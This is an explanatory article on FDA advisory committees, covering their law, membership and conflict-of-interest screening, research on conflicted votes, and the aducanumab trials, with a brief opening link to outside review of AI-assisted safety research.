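# FDA advisory committees, the aducanumab approval, and advisory review of AI-generated safety research

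## What is an FDA advisory committee, and what power does it have?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines companies may sell in the United States. An FDA advisory committee, or panel, is a standing group of outside experts that reviews evidence, usually in public, and advises the agency. FDA generally follows this advice but does not have to. In November 2020, a panel advised against treating the main trial of aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, as primary evidence that the drug works, but FDA approved it in June 2021. *Building Public Trust in Scientific Decision Making through Expert Advisory Committees* (Daval and Kesselheim, 2023) describes the outcry that followed as unprecedented in the agency's history. Anyone who wants outside checks on AI safety research, some of which AI systems now help produce, must also choose between reviewers who only advise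 and reviewers who can block a decision.

### From the sponsor's trials to FDA's decision

The company that wants to sell a drug, which regulators call the sponsor, runs and pays for the trials. After laboratory and animal work, it tests the drug in people in three phases. In phase 1, it looks for a tolerable dose in a few dozen volunteers. In phase 2, it looks for early signs of benefit, often in a few hundred patients. Approval normally depends on phase 3, in which the sponsor compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients. Before a phase 3 trial starts, the sponsor writes down its primary endpoint, the measurement that will be used to judge whether the trial succeeded. If the sponsor thinks the results are good enough, it sends FDA an application with the full record of the programme, including the trial data.

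An FDA review division that specialises in the disease examines the application. Physicians weigh benefit against harm. Statisticians rerun the sponsor's analyses on the data for individual patients and run additional ones, while pharmacologists, toxicologists and chemists check dosing, animal findings and manufacture. Specialists in each discipline write a separate review and can disagree, and a senior official then signs a single decision. FDA aims to finish most reviews within ten months, or six if the drug would be a significant improvement on existing treatment. For a drug with a new active ingredient, this period starts 60 days after submission.

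Since Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments in 1962, a sponsor has had to prove that its drug is effective as well as safe. The law requires "substantial evidence" of effectiveness, which it defines as evidence from adequate and well-controlled investigations that would let qualified experts fairly and responsibly conclude that the drug does what its label claims. Because "investigations" is plural, FDA for decades normally asked for two convincing trials. A second trial makes it much less likely that a useless drug will pass by chance. At the conventional threshold, such a drug has about a 2.5% chance, or 1 in 40, of a falsely favourable result in one trial. Its chance of getting one in both of two independent trials is 0.025 × 0.025, or 1 in 1,600. A 1997 law lets FDA accept one trial together with confirmatory evidence from other sources.

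However, the statutory definition sets no numerical threshold. It depends on what competent experts could responsibly conclude, so two groups of competent experts can reach different conclusions from the same data without either misreading the law.

After a review, FDA can approve the drug, with a label that sets out who should take it and for what, or refuse it in a complete response letter that lists the deficiencies. The letter ends that round of review, but the sponsor can supply what is missing and try again. For a serious disease without good treatments, FDA can also grant accelerated approval, which it introduced in 1992.

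Accelerated approval usually depends on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for a benefit the patient would notice. For example, a cancer trial that measures tumour shrinkage finishes sooner than one that measures survival. The evidence linking some surrogates, such as blood pressure, to patients' health is strong enough that FDA grants ordinary approval based on them. Accelerated approval is for surrogates with weaker evidence, which FDA considers "reasonably likely" to predict benefit. The sponsor must then run a confirmatory trial to show the benefit itself, and FDA may withdraw the drug if that trial fails. Both kinds of approval require substantial evidence. For accelerated approval, the sponsor must show convincingly that the drug changes the surrogate, but the benefit to patients can remain a reasoned prediction for some years.

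### The law behind the panels

FDA began consulting outside experts in the 1960s because, as Daval and Kesselheim recount, it lacked the staff to judge whether drugs were effective when Congress first required it to. Between 1966 and 1970, expert panels under the National Academy of Sciences and the National Research Council reviewed more than 4,000 formulations of drugs that had reached the market on evidence of safety alone. The panels judged whether each one worked, and FDA used their judgments to remove ineffective drugs from sale. Today's advisory committees descend directly from these panels.

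The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 set common rules for advisory committees across the federal government. Committees had multiplied since the Second World War, and Congress passed the Act largely because legislators thought many of them were wasteful and feared that they gave industry improper influence over regulators. The Act therefore requires committees to have charters, make their papers public, and keep their membership fairly balanced in points of view.

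FDA's own procedures for advisory committees date from 1979 and appear in title 21, Part 14, of the Code of Federal Regulations (2016), the official compilation of agency rules. Under its *Scope* section, an advisory committee ordinarily has a fixed membership, a defined purpose and regular meetings, and it provides independent expertise rather than advocating for any interest. A committee made up entirely of full-time federal employees does not count as an advisory committee. Most charters expire after two years unless FDA renews them. FDA lists 33 committees. It also gives a total of 50 "committees and panels", which counts the 18 panels of the medical devices committee separately in place of that committee.

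A panel on prescription drugs can advise on general matters, such as the scientific standards for a class of medicines. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Advisory Committees for Human Prescription Drugs* subpart also expressly allows it to advise on the central question in an application, which is whether the drug meets the statutory standard of proof. For most drug applications, though, FDA can decide without calling a panel.

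### Who sits on a panel

A panel ordinarily has nine standing members, including the chair. FDA appoints them for terms of one to four years. Most are physicians who treat or study the disease area, along with statisticians and other scientists. Anyone may nominate a candidate, including themselves. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, voting members serve as individuals and do not represent whoever nominated them. For a particular meeting, FDA can add temporary voting members with expertise the standing members lack, so a panel's membership may differ noticeably from one drug to the next.

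Committees also have seats for lay representatives. A consumer representative, who must have ties to a consumer or community organisation, presents the public's view. For some meetings, FDA adds a patient representative, who speaks from experience of the disease. As Daval and Kesselheim explain, FDA policy since 1998 has let consumer and patient representatives vote only if they have scientific or technical expertise and no disqualifying conflict of interest.

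The industry representative does not vote. FDA's *Advisory Committee Membership Types* describes this member as representing the affected industry as a whole, not a single firm. The representative may join the discussion. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Rights and responsibilities of nonvoting members of advisory committees* section, the representative may not make a presentation at the panel's hearing or "engage in unseemly advocacy". FDA checks members for financial conflicts before each meeting. The Commissioner, who heads the agency, can remove a member for good cause, which includes persistent absence and a demonstrated bias that prevents objective advice.

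### One meeting, step by step

The director of the review division usually decides whether to involve a panel. An FDA employee called the designated federal officer then manages the meeting. The Code of Federal Regulations section *Meetings of an advisory committee* requires this officer to approve the agenda and attend the meeting. FDA announces the meeting at least 15 days ahead in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal.

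Under FDA's guidance *Advisory Committee Meetings*, the sponsor and FDA each prepare briefing documents, which are written summaries of the evidence. Members receive them two to three weeks before the meeting, according to Daval and Kesselheim, and the public generally gets them at least two business days before. CHANCE's *FDA Advisory Committees*, which describes the statistician's role in the process, recommends that members read FDA's document first, because knowing the agency's doubts makes it easier to examine the sponsor's case. This advice assumes that the two documents come from reviewers with different views of the data.

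Members do not get the data set itself in this package, but they can ask for it. The Code of Federal Regulations entitles a member to any material available to FDA, including raw data, that the member thinks appropriate for an independent judgement. It is unclear how much a part-time adviser could do with a phase 3 data set in two or three weeks, so most members probably rely on the summaries as their evidence.

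At a meeting, the sponsor and FDA's reviewers each present their case, and committee members question both. Every meeting reserves at least an hour for the public, and patients, relatives, physicians and campaigners sign up beforehand to speak for a few minutes each. This public hearing is informal and has no rules of evidence, and only committee members, including the chair, may question speakers. FDA can close part of a meeting to protect trade secrets or personal privacy, but it may never close the whole meeting.

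The panel then turns to questions FDA staff have written. In its 2008 guidance on voting, FDA says it can learn from both a panel's discussion and its vote, but leaves open when a panel should vote. Some meetings, typically those on trial design, have no vote. When a panel does vote, its members vote electronically and all at once. Before 2008 they raised their hands in turn, and FDA changed the method to avoid any impression that members were influencing each other.

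Members usually explain their votes afterwards, one by one. Peter Stein, then director of FDA's Office of New Drugs, thought this was the main benefit of voting. "If you say no, you have to explain why it's no," he argued, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. The explanations can matter more than the count. A member who votes yes but lists serious reservations gives FDA different advice from one who votes yes without any, though both votes count the same.

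FDA later posts the transcript, minutes, slides and list of participants on its website. A member who disagrees with the majority may file a separate report.

### What the vote does in law

A majority of the voting members present decides the panel's position, but the panel has no further authority. Under the *Purpose of proceedings before an advisory committee* section of the Code of Federal Regulations, the Commissioner has "sole discretion" over what FDA does on any matter a panel has considered. FDA may approve or refuse a drug even against a unanimous vote. When FDA decides against the majority, Part 14 does not require it to wait and gives the panel no appeal. People who believe that FDA broke the procedural rules, for instance by wrongly closing a session, can petition the agency, but rejecting the panel's advice does not break the rules, because they leave the decision to the Commissioner.

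FDA's regulations give outside experts a more formal role on a Public Board of Inquiry. Such a board hears evidence and writes an initial decision, with findings and a detailed statement of its reasoning, and the agency must then base its own decision only on the record before the board. The Code of Federal Regulations classes the board as an administrative tribunal and expressly excludes it from the definition of an advisory committee. An advisory committee has none of this standing, and FDA weighs its vote alongside the staff reviews and whatever the sponsor submits after the meeting.

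FDA's duty to explain a disagreement is also weak. The same 1997 law that let FDA rely on a single trial requires it to document the rationale for its final decisions on panel recommendations, which is a weaker requirement than answering the panel in public. Daval and Kesselheim found in 2023 that FDA did not routinely give reasons for how it handled the advice. It sometimes acknowledged a recommendation in the documents that accompany an approval, but it did not respond to the panel's recommendation when it turned a drug down.

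FDA can also influence the outcome through the wording of the questions it asks the committee. The same member can answer no to "Does this trial provide primary evidence of effectiveness?" and yes to "Should FDA approve this drug?", because the first answer does not logically settle the second. FDA can later point to the difference between the two questions.

### Why FDA asks for advice it need not take

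FDA says it uses advisory committees to get expertise from outside the agency, to support openness in government, and to give patients and others a chance to be heard. FDA's *Advisory Committees*, an explanation for consumers, adds that independent advice should "lend credibility to the product review process". When it opened a nationwide search for new members on 30 September, FDA (2026) still called the panels a "cornerstone" of its work.

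FDA panels were originally created for their expertise, but that reason is somewhat weaker now that the agency employs its own specialists in trial design and statistics. Panels supplement those specialists and also provide something the staff cannot, an outside view that the public can watch being formed. The Institute of Medicine's *Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees* (1992) called the setting in which panels work a "goldfish bowl." This exposure can have effects whatever FDA decides. Daval and Kesselheim cite work by the political scientist Susan Moffitt on rofecoxib (Vioxx), a painkiller that left the market in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks. Before the withdrawal, two panel meetings on the drug had led to the first reports in the popular press of a link to heart trouble.

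Officials have disagreed about whether votes help. Robert Califf, then Commissioner, told an industry meeting in February 2023 that panels do not exist "to produce gladiator votes" and that full-time civil servants should decide on approval, according to Worst Pills, Best Pills, a consumer publication on drug safety. Committee members want to keep the vote. In 2024 interviews with 30 current and former members for the Federation of American Scientists' *The Future of Voting for FDA Advisory Committees*, 87% gave voting the highest score for importance, though the group was small and had a stake in the answer. After an open-ended discussion, FDA can fairly describe the advice as mixed, but a lopsided vote on a clear question makes that much harder, and everyone can see when the agency has gone against it.

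A panel can lend FDA credibility only if people believe that its members judge independently. After the rofecoxib withdrawal, the Institute of Medicine warned that concerns about members' independence had "cast a shadow" on the trustworthiness of the advice FDA was getting.

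## Who may sit on a panel, and how are conflicts of interest handled?

Congress and FDA protect the independence of panels mainly by looking at who would gain or lose money from a decision. Before each meeting, FDA checks panel members' finances for ties to companies that the meeting could affect. A member with a financial conflict must stay out of the meeting (recusal) unless FDA grants a waiver. The rules cover members' current finances in detail, their finances in the year before the meeting more loosely, and payments that begin after the meeting hardly at all. They also leave FDA free to choose the members.

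### The law on financial interests

Most panel members are special government employees, a legal category for people who work for the government no more than 130 days in a year. According to FDA's *Public Availability of Advisory Committee Members' Financial Interest Information and Waivers* (2014), others are regular employees of other federal agencies, such as the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, who have expertise FDA needs. The criminal conflict-of-interest statute for federal employees covers both groups, so it applies even to a university neurologist who advises FDA for two days a year.

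That statute, section 208 of title 18 of the U.S. Code, makes it a crime for government employees to take part "personally and substantially" in a matter in which they knowingly have a financial interest, and giving advice counts as taking part. The interests of some other people and organisations count as the member's own, including those of a spouse, minor children, a business partner, an employer, and any prospective employer with whom the member is negotiating. Because of these imputed interests, as lawyers call them, a professor can have a conflict through a contract between her university and the sponsor, even if she receives none of the money.

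Section 208 also allows FDA to grant conflict-of-interest waivers to its own advisers. For a special government employee on an advisory committee, the official responsible for the appointment must certify in writing that the need for the member's services outweighs the potential conflict.

A second provision, section 379d-1 of title 21 of the U.S. Code, applies only to FDA's committees and now deals mostly with recruitment and public disclosure. FDA must post each waiver on its website at least 15 days before the meeting, along with its reasons and the type, nature and size of the interest. If FDA learns of the interest less than 30 days before the meeting, it has until the day of the meeting to post the waiver. Under the 2014 guidance, FDA discloses the size as a range, such as $10,001 to $25,000, and members who do not agree to have their interests published cannot take part.

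### Screening for each meeting

FDA screens members again for every meeting, because an interest that is harmless when a panel discusses one drug can disqualify a member from discussing another. FDA (2008) set out the procedure in guidance for its staff.

Staff first determine whether the meeting concerns a "particular matter", meaning one that focuses on the interests of specific companies or an identifiable group of them. A drug application is a particular matter, but a general talk on statistical methods is not. Staff then list the products and companies that the outcome could affect, including the makers of closely competing drugs. They send each member this list with Form FDA 3410, a confidential financial disclosure form on which the member reports any related interests.

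Staff ask whether the decision would have a "direct and predictable effect" on each interest. The causal link must be close, and the possibility of gain or loss must be real, not speculative. A company's grant to the member's university for research on an unrelated product ordinarily does not meet this test. Staff also disregard interests that federal regulations treat as too remote to matter, such as holdings in a diversified mutual fund.

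Any interest that remains is disqualifying, and the 2008 guidance ruled out a waiver for the most serious ones. For example, a member could not take part if the sponsor had a research contract with the member's institution and the member was a principal investigator (the scientist in charge of the research) on the product under review. The same applied to principal investigators on a competing product for the same condition. In other cases, FDA would ordinarily consider a waiver only if the disqualifying interests of the member, spouse and minor children totaled $50,000 or less. Staff count one year's value of a multi-year contract, so a five-year consulting deal worth $100,000 counts as $20,000. Staff usually also had to document a search for an equally qualified expert with fewer conflicts.

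These calculations include only the member's current interests, so a consulting contract that ended last month and has been fully paid does not count under section 208. FDA catches some of these cases with a second check, for what it calls appearance issues. FDA's *Procedures for Evaluating Appearance Issues and Granting Authorizations*, a 2016 draft, explains that the test is whether a reasonable person who knew the facts would question the member's impartiality. Consulting for the sponsor in the 12 months before the meeting raises an appearance issue, and a close friendship with the drug's patent holder may too. Older ties usually do not, although FDA makes exceptions for long and lucrative relationships with the sponsor and for past work on the product.

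FDA can authorise a member to take part despite an appearance issue if the government's interest in having the member there outweighs the concern. It can also restrict the member's role, for instance by allowing discussion but no vote. The rule that waivers must be published does not cover these authorisations. In 2016, FDA sought comments on whether to ask members to disclose them voluntarily. So even if the website shows no waivers before a meeting, a member may still have had recent dealings with the sponsor.

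The non-voting industry representatives are outside the whole system, because they are not government employees.

### How Congress tightened the limits on waivers and then loosened them

Congress has changed its mind about how strict FDA should be about conflicts of interest. Under a 1997 law, members of drug panels could get a waiver only if it was necessary to give the panel "essential expertise". In 2006 and 2007, news organisations reported that the committees were biased towards approval and that many members had conflicts, according to *FDA Advisory Committee Conflict of Interest* (Williams, 2009), a report for Congress. Congress responded with the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007, which extended the essential-expertise test to all FDA advisory committees.

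The 2007 law also capped the share of meeting places that could go to members with waivers or similar exceptions. As the U.S. Code then read, FDA had to calculate that share for its 2007 meetings. The cap was 95% of the 2007 share in fiscal year 2008, 90% in 2009, and so on down to 75% in 2012. If members with waivers had filled 20% of the places in 2007, for example, they could have filled at most 15% in 2012. FDA could still seat experts with conflicts, but it had to decide which meetings needed them most.

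FDA had meanwhile paid a consultancy, Eastern Research Group, to study 16 recent committees. Its 2007 report, as Williams describes it, found that members with waivers appeared significantly more qualified than members without them. But FDA grants waivers to people whose expertise it particularly wants, so members with waivers would probably be more qualified on average even if plenty of good experts had no conflicts. The consultants also concluded that committees free of conflicts would be expensive and slow to assemble, and might not be feasible in some fields, according to Pink Sheet's *Advisory Committee Conflict Of Interest Waivers Get Support From Study*.

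The Food and Drug Administration Safety and Innovation Act of 2012 removed the essential-expertise test and did not renew the ceiling. Since the change took effect on 1 October 2012, the legal standard has been the general one in section 208, which weighs the need for the member against the potential conflict. Congress kept the requirement to publish waivers and told FDA to recruit more actively. At least every 180 days, FDA must ask professional societies, patient groups and others, including the companies that develop the products, to suggest possible members. It must also report to Congress each year how many people it approached who did not serve because of a disqualifying interest.

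The 2012 law did not require FDA to grant more waivers, and an agency can be stricter than a statute requires. In its 2014 guidance, FDA still referred readers to the 2008 procedure for its policy on who may take part.

### Do members with financial ties vote differently?

The best-known early study came from Peter Lurie and colleagues at Public Citizen, a consumer group that had campaigned on the issue. In 2001, the group threatened to sue FDA for not disclosing members' interests in the detail that the 1997 law required, and from January 2002 FDA released more about those interests at meetings on specific products. For their 2006 paper in the Journal of the American Medical Association, Lurie's team reviewed the records of 221 drug committee meetings held between 2001 and 2004. They counted the conflicts that members and voting consultants had disclosed and, for meetings on specific products,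 compared the votes of people with and without conflicts.

Lenzer's *Conflicts of interest are common at FDA* reports that at least one member or consultant had a conflict at 73% of the meetings, and that 28% of all members and voting consultants had one. According to HealthDay, only 1% of members had to recuse themselves, although 19% of the consulting arrangements were worth more than $10,000.

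Conflicts of interest were only weakly linked to voting. Lurie's team calculated a relative risk of 1.1 for any conflict, which they took to mean that each person with a conflict made a meeting 10% more likely to favour the drug, so that a 50% chance would become 55%. They still objected, writing that "Such a level of bias would never be tolerated in a jury" (quoted in Managed Healthcare Executive, 2006). When they removed the votes of everyone with a conflict, the margins became less favourable to the drugs, but the majority did not change at any meeting. FDA's supporters welcomed this as proof that the existing policies worked, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Conflicts on FDA Panels Detailed*.

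The result makes it unlikely that conflicted members were regularly outvoting everyone else, but it doesn't rule out their influence on the outcome. Recounting the votes without a member doesn't account for what that member said in the discussion, which may have persuaded others. Members in those years also still voted in turn, so early votes could sway later ones. The study relied on what members chose to disclose, and its voting analysis had a fairly small sample.

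Genevieve Pham-Kanter's *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (2014) used a much larger data set of 15,739 votes by 1,379 members on 1,168 questions, from 379 drug committee meetings between 1997 and 2011. It separated members with a financial tie only to the sponsor from those who also had ties to other companies. Members with an exclusive tie tended to vote in the sponsor's favour. Members with several ties showed no such bias, which The Milbank Quarterly (2016), the journal that published the study, called surprising.

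One plausible explanation is that a specialist who advises five companies doesn't depend on any one of them, and some of the five probably compete with the sponsor. If so, a rule that excludes members whose combined financial interests exceed a threshold may exclude the wrong people. Under the 2008 guidance, a member with $60,000 from several firms would ordinarily have been ineligible for a waiver, while one with $20,000 from the sponsor alone could have qualified, even though Pham-Kanter's evidence suggests the second member is the greater concern.

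Her study cannot show that the money caused the votes, because companies may hire consultants who already think well of their products and would have voted yes without being paid. All the members in the data had also passed FDA's screening, so the results are little evidence of how the people it excluded would have voted.

Researchers have also reached different results by counting ties differently. *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* found a consistent but weak link between conflicts and votes for approval when it used FDA's own narrow measure. With a broader measure of ties to drug companies, members with ties were less likely to vote for approval. Characteristics such as expertise explained members' votes better than their finances did. Ties and expertise are hard to separate because companies want to hire the same specialists that FDA does. *Experts and Financial Ties* (2016)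 used a statistical model to estimate each member's skill and financial bias separately.

Together, these studies suggest a modest average bias among members whose only tie is to the sponsor, but they do not support the claim that industry money routinely decides panel votes.

These studies all measured ties that existed by the time of the vote. A 2018 investigation by the journal Science reported that many physicians who had served on drug panels later received money from the makers of drugs they had reviewed, or from those companies' competitors. FDA's screening cannot detect such payments because they do not yet exist when the member fills in the form. Section 208 covers a future job only if the member is already negotiating for it or has an arrangement, so a member who only hopes to get work from a company later has nothing to report.

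Payments after a meeting don't prove that a company is rewarding a member's vote, because drug companies routinely hire prominent specialists and FDA chooses its panels from the same group. A better test would compare members who voted for a drug with equally prominent members who voted against it, to see whether the company later paid the first group more. FDA could restrict members' paid work for drug companies for a year or two after a meeting, but it would probably lose some candidates who earn much more from consulting than from advising the government.

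### David Knopman and the aducanumab panel

Stricter rules on independence can deprive a panel of expertise, as happened with aducanumab. David Knopman, a neurologist at the Mayo Clinic, belonged to the committee that reviewed the drug, but he reportedly had to sit out the November 2020 meeting because he had worked on its trials. Some accounts wrongly count him among the voters. BioSpace's *Aducanumab Saga Continues as FDA Committee Members Resign Over Approval* could give that impression, because it names him as a committee member and gives the vote of the 11 panellists without mentioning a recusal.

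Either of FDA's two checks could have kept him off the panel. If he still led research on aducanumab at an institution with a contract from the sponsor, the 2008 guidance ruled out a waiver. If his work had ended, he would still have had an appearance issue, and FDA lists as a general principle that a member "should not review her own work".

Knopman's case is awkward because he was critical of the drug, whereas people usually worry that an investigator will be too kind to a product he helped to test. His recusal removed a sceptic who knew from experience how the trials had worked, including practical details that a briefing document might leave out.

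FDA still had a good reason to exclude him. If the agency made exceptions for investigators who criticise a drug but not for those who praise it, it would be selecting the panel by expected vote. It would also have to find out what members thought before they had heard the evidence. A rule based on the member's role in the research avoids both problems, even though it sometimes excludes someone whose role has plainly not biased their judgement.

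Public Citizen's *Comments on the FDA's Draft Guidance on Procedures for Evaluating Appearance Issues*, submitted with seven other groups, raised the related objection that FDA was routinely excluding members for "intellectual bias", a phrase that does not appear in the draft guidance. Excluding people for expressing an opinion is much harder to defend than excluding them for running the trial. Specialists who have studied a drug closely enough to be useful have often formed a view of it, and FDA could use such a rule to remove critics.

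FDA's 2016 draft also lets the agency allow a member with an appearance issue to give a presentation and answer questions about it, without joining the panel's discussion or voting. An investigator in Knopman's position could then tell the panel what he knows while others judge the trial. Knopman's vote would not have changed the result, since no member voted in the drug's favour, but in a closely divided panel, losing one expert could change it.

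### Who chooses the members

FDA chooses panel members from among the people the conflict rules don't exclude. Panels must have fairly balanced points of view, but this limits FDA's choice only loosely because FDA itself judges what counts as balance. Political officials can go further. In 2025, the health secretary dismissed every member of a separate federal committee on vaccines.

In April 2025, FDA announced that it would limit the appointment of regulated companies' employees to its committees. This probably changes the discussion more than the votes, because industry representatives already could not vote, and section 208 already barred a company's employees from voting on their employer's product without a waiver. The policy also does not affect the academic physicians with consulting income whom Lurie and Pham-Kanter studied, because those physicians work for universities and hospitals.

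A vote in July 2026 illustrates how much can depend on appointments. An FDA panel considered whether specialised pharmacies that mix medicines for individual patients should be free to use four peptides (short chains of amino acids) that FDA had banned three years earlier over safety concerns. *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides* (Fidler, 2026) reports that narrow majorities supported all four, for uses ranging from wound healing to weight loss, although no one had tested them rigorously for those purposes. Fidler calls the result a victory for the agenda of Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, whose department includes FDA.

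When a panel's majority is narrow, a few different appointments could reverse it. Financial screening offers little protection against this, because a member with no disqualifying interest can still hold firm views that the appointing officials share. Outsiders can look up a member's waiver on FDA's website, but they have no comparable record of why FDA chose one qualified candidate over another.

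On 30 September 2026, FDA announced a nationwide search for scientific experts and consumer representatives to fill more committee seats, in fields from cancer medicine to neurology. According to *FDA Seeks To Recruit Scientific Expertise And Consumer Voices To Advisory Committees* (2026), the law firm Akin's summary of the official notices, the agency will give first consideration to candidates for voting seats whose nominations arrive by 30 November. Consumer organisations that want to help select their representatives have until 16 November to contact FDA. A wider pool of candidates could make it easier to find experts without conflicts, but FDA will still make the final choice.

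## What did the aducanumab trials show?

The panel that met in November 2020 had to judge aducanumab on two main trials of identical design, one of which had succeeded and the other failed. Biogen, the American company that developed the drug, had stopped both trials early because a calculation suggested that neither would succeed. About six months later, after analysing more data, it announced that one had worked. People who accept the same trial figures still disagree about whether the drug slows Alzheimer's disease.

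### The amyloid hypothesis

In people with Alzheimer's disease, a protein fragment called amyloid beta forms clumps, or plaques, in the brain, sometimes decades before any symptoms. According to the amyloid hypothesis, this build-up starts the disease and leads another protein, tau, to form tangles inside nerve cells, which then die. If the hypothesis is right, clearing amyloid early enough should slow a patient's decline. Aducanumab is an antibody that binds to clumped amyloid so that the body can remove it.

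Several earlier antibodies against amyloid had failed. Budd Haeberlein, Aisen and colleagues (2022) point out in *Two Randomized Phase 3 Studies of Aducanumab in Early Alzheimer's Disease* that those drugs had not reduced plaque, and that their trials had included patients at later stages of the disease and some with no amyloid at all. Supporters of the amyloid hypothesis could therefore argue that nobody had tested it properly. But plaque could also be a by-product of the disease, or do its damage so early that removing it later achieves little. In either case a drug could clear plaque without helping patients, so a trial has to measure both plaque and clinical outcomes.

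### PRIME and the two phase 3 trials

Biogen first saw encouraging results in PRIME (Study 103), a phase 1 trial in which patients with early Alzheimer's disease received monthly infusions of aducanumab or a placebo. *Second-generation anti-amyloid monoclonal antibodies for Alzheimer's disease* reports 197 patients, while *Aducanumab Therapy to Treat Alzheimer's Disease* reports 165, probably because the lower figure leaves out patients who joined later. Patients on higher doses had more plaque removed and declined more slowly. However, the main comparison included only about 30 patients at each fixed dose, and clinical decline was an exploratory endpoint, which Biogen measured to look for leads rather than to prove a benefit.

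Biogen then went to phase 3 without running a phase 2 trial. ENGAGE (Study 301) treated its first patient in August 2015 and EMERGE (Study 302) followed a month later. Together they ran at 348 sites in 20 countries, and 1,647 patients in ENGAGE and 1,638 in EMERGE received at least one infusion. The patients were 50 to 85 years old, had mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia, and had amyloid on a brain scan.

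Each trial randomly assigned equal numbers of patients to placebo, a low dose or a high dose, with infusions every four weeks for 76 weeks. The target dose also depended on whether a patient carried ApoE ε4, a gene variant that makes brain swelling on these drugs more likely. About two-thirds of patients carried it. The low-dose target was 3 mg per kilogram of body weight for carriers and 6 mg/kg for non-carriers. The high-dose target was at first 6 mg/kg for carriers and 10 mg/kg for non-carriers.

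The primary endpoint was the change in score on the Clinical Dementia Rating–Sum of Boxes (CDR-SB) after 78 weeks. A clinician interviews the patient and someone who knows the patient well, then rates six areas: memory, orientation, judgement, community affairs, home and hobbies, and personal care. According to *Lessons Learned from Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer's Disease*, each area gets 0 for no impairment, 0.5 for very mild, 1 for mild, 2 for moderate or 3 for severe. The total runs from 0 to 18, and a higher score is worse.

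Biogen expected patients on placebo to worsen by about 2 points. It made the trials large enough to have a 90% chance of detecting a difference of 0.5 points, or 25% less decline.

### Why Biogen stopped both trials in March 2019

Biogen had planned a futility analysis, an interim calculation of whether the trials were still likely to succeed. If a drug has almost no chance of succeeding, stopping early spares patients the infusions and side effects. An outside contractor, IQVIA, did the calculation, and an independent committee reviewed it.

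The calculation estimates conditional power, the probability that the finished trial will show a statistically significant benefit, given the results so far. Patients who have already finished determine part of the final result. Statisticians must assume how well the drug will work in the rest, and that assumption can decide the outcome of the calculation.

Suppose a trial is halfway through and the benefit so far is one standard error above zero. (The standard error measures how far chance typically moves an estimate.) To succeed, the trial must finish at least 1.96 standard errors above zero. If the drug does as well in the second half as in the first, the expected final result is 1.41 standard errors above zero, because doubling the data shrinks the standard error. The chance of reaching 1.96 is then about 22%. If the drug does nothing in the second half, the expected final result is 0.71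 standard errors and the chance drops to about 4%.

To calculate conditional power, Biogen assumed that the remaining data in each trial would show the average effect across both trials. The trials had the same design, so a pooled estimate seemed more reliable than a separate one for each trial. Biogen planned to declare futility if conditional power was below 20% for both dose groups in both trials.

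By 26 December 2018, the cut-off for the futility analysis, 49% of patients in EMERGE and 57% in ENGAGE had been in the trial long enough to reach week 78. Patients on the high dose had declined 18% less than those on placebo in EMERGE and 15% more in ENGAGE. These effects largely cancelled out when averaged across the two trials. The results met the criteria for futility, and Biogen stopped both trials on 21 March 2019.

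Patients had kept coming to their visits, so the data up to 20 March, the day before the announcement, contained 65% more observations than the futility analysis had used. In this larger data set, the high-dose group declined 22% less than the placebo group in EMERGE and 2% more in ENGAGE. Biogen also redid the futility calculation, using each trial's own results to predict its remaining results. Conditional power for the high dose was 59% in EMERGE and 0% in ENGAGE, so the trials would have continued.

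The extra data therefore changed EMERGE's result less than Biogen's reversal might suggest. The high-dose group was already ahead in December, but pooling the two trials had obscured its lead. Budd Haeberlein and colleagues call the futility prediction inaccurate because it assumed similar effects in both trials, although it was right about ENGAGE. Pooling was a mistake if the drug worked better in EMERGE, but it was sensible if the true effect was the same in both trials, in which case EMERGE's later result benefited from chance.

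Stopping early also left gaps in the data, because only 55% of patients completed the trials. Budd Haeberlein, Aisen and Barkhof (2022) report in their *Supplementary Information* that the EMERGE result stayed significant under several assumptions about the missing data. Under the harshest assumption, patients lost any benefit as soon as they dropped out. The gaps alone are therefore unlikely to explain EMERGE's positive result.

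### The final results

In EMERGE, patients on the high dose worsened by 0.39 points less on the CDR-SB than patients on placebo (95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.69 points less; p = 0.012). In ENGAGE, they worsened by 0.03 points more (confidence interval 0.26 points less to 0.33 points more; p = 0.833). Accounts of ENGAGE differ on the sign of this difference, but higher CDR-SB scores are worse, so +0.03 slightly favours placebo. *Is Aducanumab for LMICs?* also describes the high-dose result as numerically worse than placebo.

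The trials had three secondary endpoints: a short cognitive test (MMSE), a longer one (ADAS-Cog13) and a measure of everyday activities (ADCS-ADL-MCI). The table gives the difference between the high dose and placebo on all four scales.

| Scale and range | Better score | EMERGE | ENGAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDR-SB, 0–18 | Lower | −0.39 (p = 0.012) | +0.03 (p = 0.833) |
| MMSE, 0–30 | Higher | +0.6 (p = 0.049) | −0.1 (p = 0.811) |
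| ADAS-Cog13, 0–85 | Lower | −1.40 (p = 0.010) | −0.59 (p = 0.258) |
| ADCS-ADL-MCI, 0–53 | Higher | +1.7 (p < 0.001) | +0.7 (p = 0.151) |

The low dose did not produce a significant benefit on any of these scales in either trial, though most of its results favoured the drug.

News reports often described the EMERGE result as a 22% slowing of decline. This is the same 0.39-point difference, since patients on placebo worsened by 1.74 points and patients on the high dose by 1.35. The percentage sounds larger because patients at this stage decline slowly. The average benefit over 18 months was smaller than the half-point step between no impairment and very mild impairment in one of the six areas.

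Aducanumab clearly removed plaque in both trials. After 78 weeks, amyloid levels had fallen below a proposed threshold for a positive scan in 48% of the high-dose patients scanned in EMERGE and 31% of those scanned in ENGAGE. FDA later approved the drug on the basis of plaque removal. The ENGAGE results fit poorly with that reasoning, because high-dose patients lost a lot of plaque but did no better than patients on placebo.

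### Brain swelling and bleeding

The main side effects were amyloid-related imaging abnormalities (ARIA), which are swelling or small bleeds seen on brain scans. Either kind of ARIA affected 42% of high-dose patients in EMERGE and 41% in ENGAGE, compared with 10% on placebo in each trial. Swelling alone affected 35% of high-dose patients in EMERGE and 36% in ENGAGE, and 26% of low-dose patients in both. Among high-dose patients in the two trials combined, swelling affected 65% of those with two copies of the gene variant ApoE ε4 and 35% of those with one.

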